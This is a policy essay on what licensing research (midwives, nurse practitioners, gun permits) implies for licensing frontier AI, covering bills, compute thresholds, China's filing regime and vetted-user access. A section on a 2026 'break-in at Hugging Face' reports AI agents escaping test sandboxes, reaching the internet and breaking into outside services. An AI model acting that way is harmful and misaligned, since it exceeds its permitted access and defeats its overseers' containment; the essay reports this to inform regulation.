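The clearest evidence that a medical licence saved lives concerns midwives. In the early twentieth century, between six and nine American mothers died for every thousand births, often from infections that handwashing could have prevented. Midwives attended about half of all births in 1900, and many had no formal training. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring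 a licence reduced maternal deaths by about 7%.

The effect on women treated by midwives was probably larger than that average. If midwives attended 30% of births and their patients faced the same risk as everyone else, a 7% fall overall would require a 23% fall among their patients. Some of the fall may have come from women switching to doctors rather than from better midwives. The licence also came at a time when a little training in hygiene could prevent many deaths, so an extra year of study for a modern midwife would not necessarily do as much.

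Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, asked whether American professions in the same period sought licences to protect the public or to shut out competitors. They examined entry into eleven occupations and, for medicine, earnings, death rates and malpractice. They concluded that protecting the public was the better explanation, because licensing spread as medicine and other fields became too specialised for customers to judge quality. Their death records were patchy, since only ten states and Washington, D.C., belonged to the national death registration system in 1900.

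Modern researchers cannot observe states introducing licences for doctors, so they study rules on who else may do a doctor's work. A nurse practitioner is a nurse with postgraduate training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. Some states let nurse practitioners work independently, while others require a doctor's involvement. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by between 3% and 16%. Doctors earned more under these rules and nurse practitioners earned less. Infant mortality and malpractice premiums did not change, but both are crude measures of quality, because a slightly worse check-up would rarely kill a baby or lead to a lawsuit.

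*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) measures quality more precisely, using data from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where nurse practitioners can treat patients without a doctor's supervision. Patients who arrive when more nurse practitioners are on duty are more likely to see one, whatever their illness, so the researchers could compare similar patients. Those who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions than those who saw a doctor, and the gap was larger in more complex cases.

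The two studies are compatible, because a healthy child's check-up is much easier than an emergency. Together they support reserving difficult cases for doctors more strongly than they support reserving routine ones. Even in emergencies, professional title only roughly predicts performance, since a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would perform better than a randomly chosen doctor about 38% of the time.

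Restrictions can also harm patients by making care harder to get. In *Nurse Practitioner Independence, Health Care Utilization, and Health Outcomes*, Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that after states let nurse practitioners work independently, people had more routine check-ups and made fewer emergency visits for conditions that ordinary care can manage. A study of treated patients alone would miss this benefit.

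### What customers and workers pay

Many occupations besides medicine require a licence, and economists have found clearer costs than benefits from licensing them. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) found that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. The licence itself probably adds less than that, because some of the difference may reflect skill or ambition that the survey did not record.

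Licences raise pay partly by keeping people out. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, compared neighbouring areas on opposite sides of state borders, where workers face similar local economies but different rules. Licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%. Those kept out could include incompetent workers, whom the licence is supposed to exclude, and capable people who could not afford the course or the months without pay.

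A licence that is valid in only one state also discourages people from moving to another. Johnson and Kleiner (2020), in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, found that people in occupations with state-specific exams were 7% less likely than others to move between states. An earlier draft had put the difference at 36%. The smaller effect still matters, but the revision is a reason not to rely on any single estimate.

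Licensing may raise prices even when customers take little notice of it. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a website where people hire workers such as plumbers and painters (*Consumer Protection in an Online World*, 2020). The site displayed a badge once it had verified a worker's licence, and the delay before the badge appeared had little to do with the quality of the work. Customers were hardly more likely to choose a worker after the badge appeared, although they cared a lot about price and reviews. In states with stricter licensing rules, prices were higher and there were fewer competing bids, but reviews were no better.

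Customers might ignore the badge because they assume that the site or the state has already kept out anyone dangerous. Reviews also miss some of the harm that licensing should prevent, since a customer may give an electrician five stars the day after he rewires the kitchen and have a fire three years later. The study is good evidence that licences don't help people choose between painters, but much weaker evidence on whether licensing prevents hidden electrical faults.

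In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) examined the dental records of 464 new Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with stricter licensing for dentists did not have healthier teeth, but people in those states paid more for dental care.

Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated the gains and losses from licensing, inferring quality from what customers were willing to pay. Customers valued licensed work more highly, which made up for about 80% of the higher prices. Workers bore most of the loss, because higher pay did not fully compensate them for the extra training. Licensing reduced the total value that an occupation created for its workers and customers by about 12%. The estimate depends on occupations that some states license and others don't, so it is a poor guide to the effects of licensing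 surgeons, whom every state licenses.

### Nobody has tested medicine without licences

These studies measure the effects of adjusting a licensing rule. When a state lets nurse practitioners prescribe more drugs, they still need licences and degrees, and they still face employers' checks and the threat of lawsuits. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that states should stop licensing doctors and let reputation, employers and voluntary certificates protect patients. No rich country has tried this, so researchers have no modern experiment to test his proposal.

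Rural India may be the nearest thing to a test of medicine without licensing, because many people there practise illegally and the authorities rarely stop them. For *In Urban and Rural India, a Standardized Patient Study Showed Low Levels of Provider Training and Huge Quality Gaps*, Das, Holla and colleagues (2012) sent trained actors to describe the same symptoms to different practitioners. In rural Madhya Pradesh, 67% of the practitioners they sampled had no medical qualification. Correct diagnoses were rare, which suggests that patients' choices alone did not drive out bad practitioners. Yet the qualified doctors followed clinical checklists only slightly better than the unqualified practitioners, and a licence achieves little if the training behind it is poor or the doctor makes no effort.

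The value of medical licensing can't be measured by adding up the small effects of marginal requirements, because the first requirement, such as teaching a midwife to wash her hands, may save far more lives than the tenth. If so, studies of the tenth will make licensing look nearly worthless even though abolishing it would be a disaster.

### Why anyone can measure these effects

Researchers have struggled to measure the effects of gun laws, even with tens of thousands of gun deaths a year. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* describes the evidence for most individual policies as weak or inconclusive. One reason is limited funding. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* says the federal government has given this research very little support since at least 1996.

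Researchers could study firearm permits and midwife licensing because many states set their own rules and changed them at different times. Connecticut's permit law, for example, could be studied by comparing the state with 39 others. The harms were also frequent enough to make large changes easy to detect. In a state with 300 gun homicides a year, chance typically moves the total by about 17, or 6%, so a 24% rise stands out quickly, even if its cause remains disputed.

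Rare catastrophes give researchers much less data. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening somewhere in the world each year, and a new licensing law cuts that chance to 0.5%. Over 2,000 years, the expected number of disasters would be about 20 without the law and 10 with it. Even a researcher who knew the old risk exactly would have only about a 70% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. After 20 years, there would most likely have been no disasters with or without the law, and both its supporters and its opponents could claim that the record supported them.

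A change to licensing in one place may also affect the places it is compared with. Guns bought in Missouri after the repeal could end up in Illinois, which would raise homicides there and make the repeal look less harmful than it was. Li and colleagues suspected this when their comparison with Missouri's neighbours gave a much less certain result. A disaster that crossed every border would leave no unaffected comparison group, because it would harm places with strict licences as well as places with none.

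Researchers can partly get round this by measuring something more common that should come before the harm, as Li's team did with recently sold guns. An authority could count near misses, failed inspections or stolen materials before any disaster. Gun researchers can check whether newer guns at crime scenes are associated with more deaths, because both occur every year. But if a disaster has never happened, nobody can check in this way whether fewer near misses mean a lower risk.

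## What an AI licence would cover: developers, training runs, models and users

Legislators have to decide what an AI licence should apply to before there is a statistical record of AI disasters. It could apply to a data centre, a company, the training of a model, the company's own use of that model, the model's release, or the people who use it. The choice matters because a danger that appears at one of these points may cause harm before a licence at the next one applies.

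### Where a licence could apply

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages. The developer first secures thousands of specialised chips, either its own or rented from a cloud company. It then trains the model, starting with a program full of random numbers and using huge amounts of data to adjust them until the program can write software or solve maths problems. Finally, it deploys the model, either by giving customers access over the internet or by publishing it for anyone to download.

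A state could require a separate licence at each stage, or a single one that covers them all. In an example from Smith, an analyst at RAND, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

The data centre is the easiest of these to find, because a large one draws as much power as a town. Inspectors could visit it as they visit an embryo clinic, and a licence could require strong computer security and checks on who rents the chips. Smith's main reason for licensing at this stage is that a foreign state could steal an unreleased model from a badly protected data centre. But the data centre's owner may know little about what a tenant is training, and the same chips can do plenty of harmless work.

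U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is a much blunter control at this stage. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law on AI safeguards. This would slow the growth of computing power but would not control what companies train in existing data centres.

Licensing the developer is more like licensing a doctor. An authority would examine the company's security, its testing and who can stop a training run, and the licence would then cover successive models. The authority could also require the company to name a senior person who answers for breaches, as British embryo clinics must. Few companies build frontier models, so the authority could examine each company closely. But a careful company can still build a dangerous model, and a good record with earlier models is weak evidence that a far more capable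 one will be safe.

A licence for each training run lets an authority step in before a dangerous model exists. Developers have to reserve chips well ahead, which gives them a natural time to apply. However, the examiner can see only a plan. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and that developers may fail to notice them. It therefore defines frontier models as ones that could have such abilities, whether or not anyone has found them. A training licence based on that definition would burden the developers of many models that turn out to be harmless.

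The conditions attached to a licence would therefore matter more than the initial decision to grant it. Smith suggests testing the model at regular intervals during training. The authority could then stop a run if a test went badly, much as a supervising surgeon can take over from a trainee. Training has no clear end, though, because developers keep adjusting a model and finding new ways to get more out of it. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments when that happens, even after release.

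Before release, a company's staff may use a new model for months to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. A licence for internal use could limit which systems the model can reach and require someone to monitor it. The start of internal use is hard to identify because staff try out partly trained versions all the time. No authority could approve every experiment. Biber and Ruhl's general permit would suit most of this work. The authority would allow ordinary internal use on stated conditions and require specific permission only for riskier work, such as testing whether a model can break into computers.

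A licence to release a model resembles the approval of a new medicine, because examiners can test the finished product. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of possible decisions, from unrestricted release to no release, with release under extra safeguards in between.

If an authority withdraws permission for a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off. Withdrawing permission for an open-weight model has little effect, because everyone who downloaded it still has a copy. A sensible release licence would put the two in separate tiers and set a much harder test for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone.

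### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during testing, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also got into four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

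The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. A licence for release alone, even one already held for the same models, would not have covered the break-in, because it would have dealt with customers' access. OpenAI was running the agents itself, and no customer was involved. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, defines deploying a system as releasing it, selling it or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", according to the copy on Congress.wiki. OpenAI had given nobody access to the agents that broke out, so under that definition it had not deployed them.

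Release licensing could make such accidents more common. An examiner deciding whether to approve a model will want to know whether it can break into computers, and the obvious way to find out is to let it try. Developers would run more of these tests if permission to release a model depended on the results. A state that requires dangerous tests should control how people run them, as it does with research on dangerous germs.

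Such a rule would have to cover testing firms too. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments run by third parties and got into the systems of three organisations. In a separate case, a testing mistake gave a Meta model internet access, and the model hacked another company.

Nobody knows how much of the total danger comes before release, but that share limits what a release licence can achieve. If a share *u* of the expected harm arises before release, and examiners prevent a share *s* of the rest, the licence prevents

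*(1 − u) · s*

of the total. Suppose that *u* is 30% and *s* is 80%. The licence then prevents 56% of the harm, and even perfect examiners could prevent only 70%.

The break-in is weaker evidence that a licence for internal use would have worked. OpenAI thought the test environment was isolated, and an inspector might have thought so too unless they had the skill to find a hole that OpenAI's own engineers had missed. Having the power to intervene may not be enough either, as the police in Plymouth could have kept the gunman's shotgun but gave it back.

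A duty to report incidents might not have given an authority all the facts either. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI disclosed the break-in in late July but acknowledged the four other services only later. Live monitoring, or an inspector inside the company, might have revealed more at the start.

### What a licence would look like in law

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the idea famous in May 2023 when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

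Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework in September 2023. It covered companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models and companies that make AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. S. 2938, which Hawley introduced two years later, is narrower and concentrates on the most powerful models.

| Proposal | What it controls | Trigger | Authority | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
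|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Developers' work on advanced models | A level of capability | New agency | Loss of the licence | Never became law; Altman has since opposed approval before release |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Developers | Powerful general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Independent oversight body | Official enforcement and private lawsuits | Framework only |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Release outside the company | Very large training compute | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | Not passed |
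| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Development and release, with a ban on superintelligence | Advanced AI and listed dangerous abilities | New federal department | Dissolution of the company; up to 20 years in prison | Not passed |
| Amodei, 2026 | Training, internal use and release | Frontier models | Government agencies and testers they license | Agency blocks the model | Outline for a law |

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the minimum fine as $1 million a day, which would ruin a small firm. But a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 1% of its revenue. As introduced, the bill also made release depend on taking part in the government's testing programme but not on passing, so it fell short of a licence.

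An earlier Senate bill, S. 5616 of 2024, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release. It would also have placed duties on data centres. According to the official text on GovInfo, new requirements should not keep out new entrants. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

These bills choose different authorities for understandable reasons. Smith notes that the Commerce Department already deals with chip exports and AI testing, while the Energy Department has national laboratories, supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets. A new agency could concentrate on AI but would have to recruit all its experts. Smith thinks any of them would need its own technical staff and the ability to act fast.

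ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed three licences in *A Narrow Path* (2024). One would cover large data centres, another the training of powerful models, and a third the applications that people build on those models. The third licence would address a real problem, because another company can give a model tools that its developer never tested. It would also have by far the most applicants, since thousands of companies may build on one model.

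### A ban at the top

The strictest American proposal came after the July break-in, from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new agency had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

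The structure resembles British embryo law, which permits some research under licence but forbids anyone to keep an embryo past 14 days. That limit is easy to measure, but the definition of superintelligence was still changing in September. The sponsors' first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Three weeks later, the definition required a system to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also covered systems able to disempower humanity.

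That change could determine whether the ban applies to products already on sale. Today's models match people at many tasks, so a prosecutor could have argued that the first version covered some of them. The second version is less likely to cover existing products, but it leaves open how to count domains.

The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Testing for weapons design is sensible. Deception is a much looser category because ordinary chatbots can already mislead people, and the ban's reach would depend on how the new department interpreted it.

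The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a less drastic law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier.

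Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. These assessments would cover the period before release, which release licensing misses. Embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, could check what the company did after each assessment.

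Amodei also wants government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, to carry out mandatory tests. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as favouring "blocking the training or deployment" of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic had proposed in June that an agency should be able to block or withdraw models, and that Amodei compared this to aircraft inspection.

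The difference between a licence and a power to block matters when an agency is slow or short of staff. A developer who needs a licence must wait for the agency to respond, while one subject only to a veto can go ahead in the meantime. A veto therefore suits a regulator that can examine a model quickly, but it gives little protection if the regulator takes three months to understand the model.

Amodei suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Like a waiting period for a gun, this speed limit would delay everyone, and nobody would have to judge the applicants. If a company trained a new frontier model every three months, a 90-day wait would mean its newest model almost never helped to build the next one. If it trained one a year, the wait would last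 about a quarter of the year.

Anthropic has started with 14 days, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the model's alignment. These steps show that a leading developer can wait a few weeks, but they are not licence conditions, because Anthropic can change them whenever it likes.

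### Laws that stop short of a licence

Several places already regulate frontier AI, but most of their rules don't amount to licensing, because either officials can't refuse permission in advance or a developer can lawfully go ahead without it.

| Rule | Main requirement | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Registration and general standards |
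| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers register with the state | Registration, with disclosure |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers may share models with the government before release | Voluntary testing |

The EU AI Act comes closest to licensing. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can impose heavy fines. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model, so these powers usually apply after it is on the market. The Act also bans a few uses of AI, and makers of some high-risk systems will have to show that their systems meet set standards, often by assessing themselves.

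California's law covers internal use better than some of the licensing bills do. When large developers assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, they must send summaries to the state. Officials can learn from these that a company is worried about its test environment, but the law doesn't let them forbid the test.

The federal order is weaker still. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as a voluntary process for sharing models before release. Amodei argued at the time that the testing should be mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Developers who volunteer are also a poor sample, because those with something to hide have the most reason not to take part.

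Congress could write stronger rules without creating a licence. A House discussion draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, a statutory basis, and defines a class of independent verification organisations (Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*). Outside examiners can catch a careless developer, but what happens next depends on whether anyone has the authority to stop the developer from proceeding.

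### China's filing and India's two weeks

China has run the largest real trial of requiring permission before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. The law calls this a filing, but it works as a licence. Officials can refuse it, and launching without their acceptance is unlawful. In practice, officials test the service, and companies wait for acceptance before a full launch.

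Baidu, for example, demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. Companies that only build an app on a model that has already passed go through a simpler registration, which reduces the number of full examinations.

A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should prepare. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Without the second limit, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused to answer almost anything. Few licensing tests set such explicit limits on both kinds of error, answering what should be refused and refusing what should be answered.

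Much of the Chinese test concerns political content, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore have had an accident like OpenAI's during a test that needed no permission. China has shown that a state can examine hundreds of AI services before launch while its AI industry keeps growing, but not that these examinations prevent disasters. Officials publish lists of the services that passed without saying how many failed.

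On 1 March 2024 India's government issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in the country. It came soon after Google's Gemini chatbot had angered ministers with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Start-ups protested, and a minister said within days that the rule was meant for large platforms. On 15 March a new advisory dropped the permission requirement but kept the duty to warn users that a model might be unreliable.

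The advisory had almost none of the parts of a working licence. It set no entry test or deadline for a decision, and lawyers doubted that the government had the power to require permission this way. Its trigger was also too broad, since every chatbot makes mistakes and could count as unreliable. India's retreat is therefore weak evidence against AI licensing in general, but it does show how quickly a government may have to retreat if it announces a ban before it has a way to grant exceptions.

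### Vetted users

Finally, a state could license users. Examining everyone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would make no sense, but some users want help that others could use to do harm. A security specialist may need to write code that breaks into a system to find its weaknesses, and a vaccine researcher may need to ask about a virus in detail that would be worrying if anyone else asked.

Developers have begun to sort these users themselves. Their public models refuse many requests about hacking and dangerous biology, but applicants who pass a check can use versions with lighter safeguards. In February 2026, for instance, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fewer refusals if they verify their identity. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the filters it uses to block questions about biological weapons.

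This private form of licensing resembles a British firearm certificate more than a medical licence, because the firm cares more about who the applicants are and why they need the capability than about their skill. A hospital's security team has a good reason to test its own network, just as the deer stalker in Norfolk has a good reason to own a rifle.

A developer can watch its users much more closely than the police can watch gun owners. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can check each request and cut someone off in seconds. The police may learn how someone uses a rifle only after a shooting. However, a stolen password is harder to notice than a stolen gun because the owner still has it, and a whole team may share one approved account.

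The entry check is weaker than the one for a gun. A company can't search police intelligence, ask a doctor for a medical history or interview the applicant's partner. It also earns money from the customers it approves. No court is set up to hear appeals from applicants who think they were refused unfairly. Applicants who were rightly refused can try another developer or an open-weight model, because no law makes it an offence to use such a model without approval.

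A state could turn the practice into a real licence by deciding who qualifies and requiring every developer to check for the licence before lifting its safeguards. Security specialists would then need to pass only one examination, and a specialist who lost the licence at one company would lose it everywhere. But the state would also have a list of everyone allowed to use the most dangerous tools, and foreign spies would want to steal it.

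## Where to set AI thresholds and how to examine an applicant

A law that licenses frontier AI has to specify which developers must apply and what they must show. Legislators usually decide who must apply by setting a threshold, such as an amount of training compute or developer revenue. Deciding what applicants must show is harder, because examiners have to judge the safety of a model that even its developers don't fully understand.

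### Counting operations

The most common threshold is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can estimate the figure before they start, so an authority knows in advance who needs permission. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) points out that training on this scale is also hard to hide, because only a few data centres can handle it.

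Compute resembles barrel length or calibre in firearms law. An inspector can measure it, and more of it usually means a more capable model, but it is only loosely tied to harm. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that no research has found models above 10²⁶ FLOP to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. That figure appeared in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's supporters wanted a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

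In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time. It was the next big advance, and it didn't depend on a much larger training run. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and maths, though it almost certainly fell below the proposed threshold. The same model can be more or less capable depending on how much computing its owner lets it use while answering, which isn't included in training compute.

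Even the figure for training compute is ambiguous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions a statute would have to settle. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and the law might or might not count that computing. Training runs crash and restart from a saved copy, so some of the work is done twice. A model that kept learning after release would never finish training, so its total would keep rising. Companies could choose whichever counting method kept them just under the threshold, and regulators would then have to check those calculations instead of assessing the danger.

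### How a fixed number drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If a capability needs *C₀* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it needs

*C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ*

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The table shows how quickly it would drop below a threshold at that level.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
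|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

Estimates of the real rate cover most of this range. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8 times a year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. In early 2025, Amodei guessed about four times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) concluded that there may be no single rate, because some improvements save much more computing in large models than in small ones. Legislators therefore can't rely on a yearly reduction written into the statute to keep the threshold in line with the danger.

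Spending on training has also grown, and Salvador estimates that training compute has more than quadrupled each year since 2017. GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many models that are no longer near the frontier while missing smaller new ones that can do what only the largest once could.

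Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because one requires lowering it and the other requires raising it. If the law is meant to stop a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall over time and will cover more and more companies. But if the law is meant to cover only the newest models, whose dangers nobody has yet explored, the threshold has to rise. Legislators need to decide which aim the law has before they debate where to set the threshold.

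### Other ways to draw the line

A law can instead select companies by size. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Accountants already audit revenue, but it is a poor sign of danger because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it has sold anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the threshold on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. They say that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and that financial regulators already oversee companies whose risky products change quickly. Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as carelessness with research secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems. The drawback is that the law could also cover a company that spends heavily on harmless products, although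 officials could give it an easier examination.

The most direct threshold is what the model can do. A law could, for instance, apply its strictest tier to any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute or revenue is, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and by then someone may have misused or stolen the model. Experts also disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them.

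Developers already sort their own models by risk. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" categories, each of which calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because, it said, it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need it, though it had not established that it was. It would be sensible for a licensing authority to copy this burden of proof. But companies can change the levels they set for themselves, and two companies may put equally dangerous models in different classes.

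| Threshold | Known before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Becomes a worse guide as methods improve |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Misses rich developers with nothing to sell |
| Developer's spending on AI | Yes | Covers big spenders whose models are harmless |
| Measured capability | No | Needs a reliable test |
| Developer's own risk level | Only as a forecast | The developer can change it |

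The authority could use thresholds for compute or spending to determine which developers must contact it, and then use tests to determine how strictly to treat each model. If the first threshold were set too low, a harmless developer would have to do some paperwork but would avoid a full examination. The remaining danger would be a small developer with a powerful model that didn't reach either threshold.

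### Letting an agency move the line

Any numerical threshold goes out of date, so legislators may want to let an agency change it. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions each year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

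The Commission can respond faster, but its power to designate individual models is easier to abuse. An official could use it against a company that had criticised the government, or leave out one with good political connections. A change to the general threshold is less open to favouritism because it applies to everyone. The law can reduce the risk of abuse by making the agency publish its criteria in advance, give reasons and defend its decision in court. Vague criteria would weaken these protections and might not survive a legal challenge. Oregon's Supreme Court, for example, blocked a gun-safety course that the law had barely described.

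Regulators face a similar choice over what to require of developers above the threshold. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to run a named test. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear what companies must do, but they soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding more rules as regulators learn.

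This advice assumes that officials are better at judging a company's safety practices than at designing them, and that large developers can tolerate some uncertainty. Both assumptions are plausible. But a broad principle gives officials a lot of discretion when they have the least experience, which makes the right of appeal more important.

### An exam, a residency and a trial

A new doctor has passed examinations and works under supervision, and the drugs she prescribes have been through clinical trials. AI has rough counterparts to all three. Evaluations, which are sets of questions and tasks, serve as the examination. A limited release to closely monitored users resembles a residency. An uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without, is the closest equivalent to a clinical trial.

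The AI tests are weaker than their medical counterparts. Medical examiners usually know the right answer, but someone testing whether a model can find a new way to attack a computer network may not. A developer may replace or alter a model within months, which leaves less time to observe it than the years supervisors spend watching a trainee surgeon. An uplift study can measure how much a model helps students with laboratory work, but researchers can't ethically let them finish a weapon to see if it works.

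### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether governments could regulate frontier AI as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines. They argue that approval regulation depends on the regulator's power both to require tests and to refuse permission because of the results. Without tests, the regulator would have to guess when to refuse permission, and firms would have less reason to test well if it could not refuse.

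Firms that need approval run more tests, and follow the regulator's methods more closely, than they otherwise would. Most of the cost of approval comes from these tests, not the official decision. Drug companies earn most of their profit from new products, so they have a strong reason not to mislead an agency whose approval they will soon need again. Salvador expects AI developers to have the same incentive, since a new model overtakes the old one every year or so.

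Drug regulation also depends on several facts about the industry. Carpenter and Ezell compare them with frontier AI.

| What approval regulation needs | New medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule | A model that developers and customers keep changing |
| Identifiable firms | Companies that sponsor registered trials | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
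| Tests that measure risk | Known harms, counted in large samples | Unfamiliar harms and little data |
| Testing that others can see | Hospitals, doctors and statisticians take part | Developers can test in private |
| Development that others can see | Insurers and prescribers notice unapproved drugs | Large training runs are visible, but later changes may not be |
| Supporting institutions | Medical professions, insurers and courts | Still developing |

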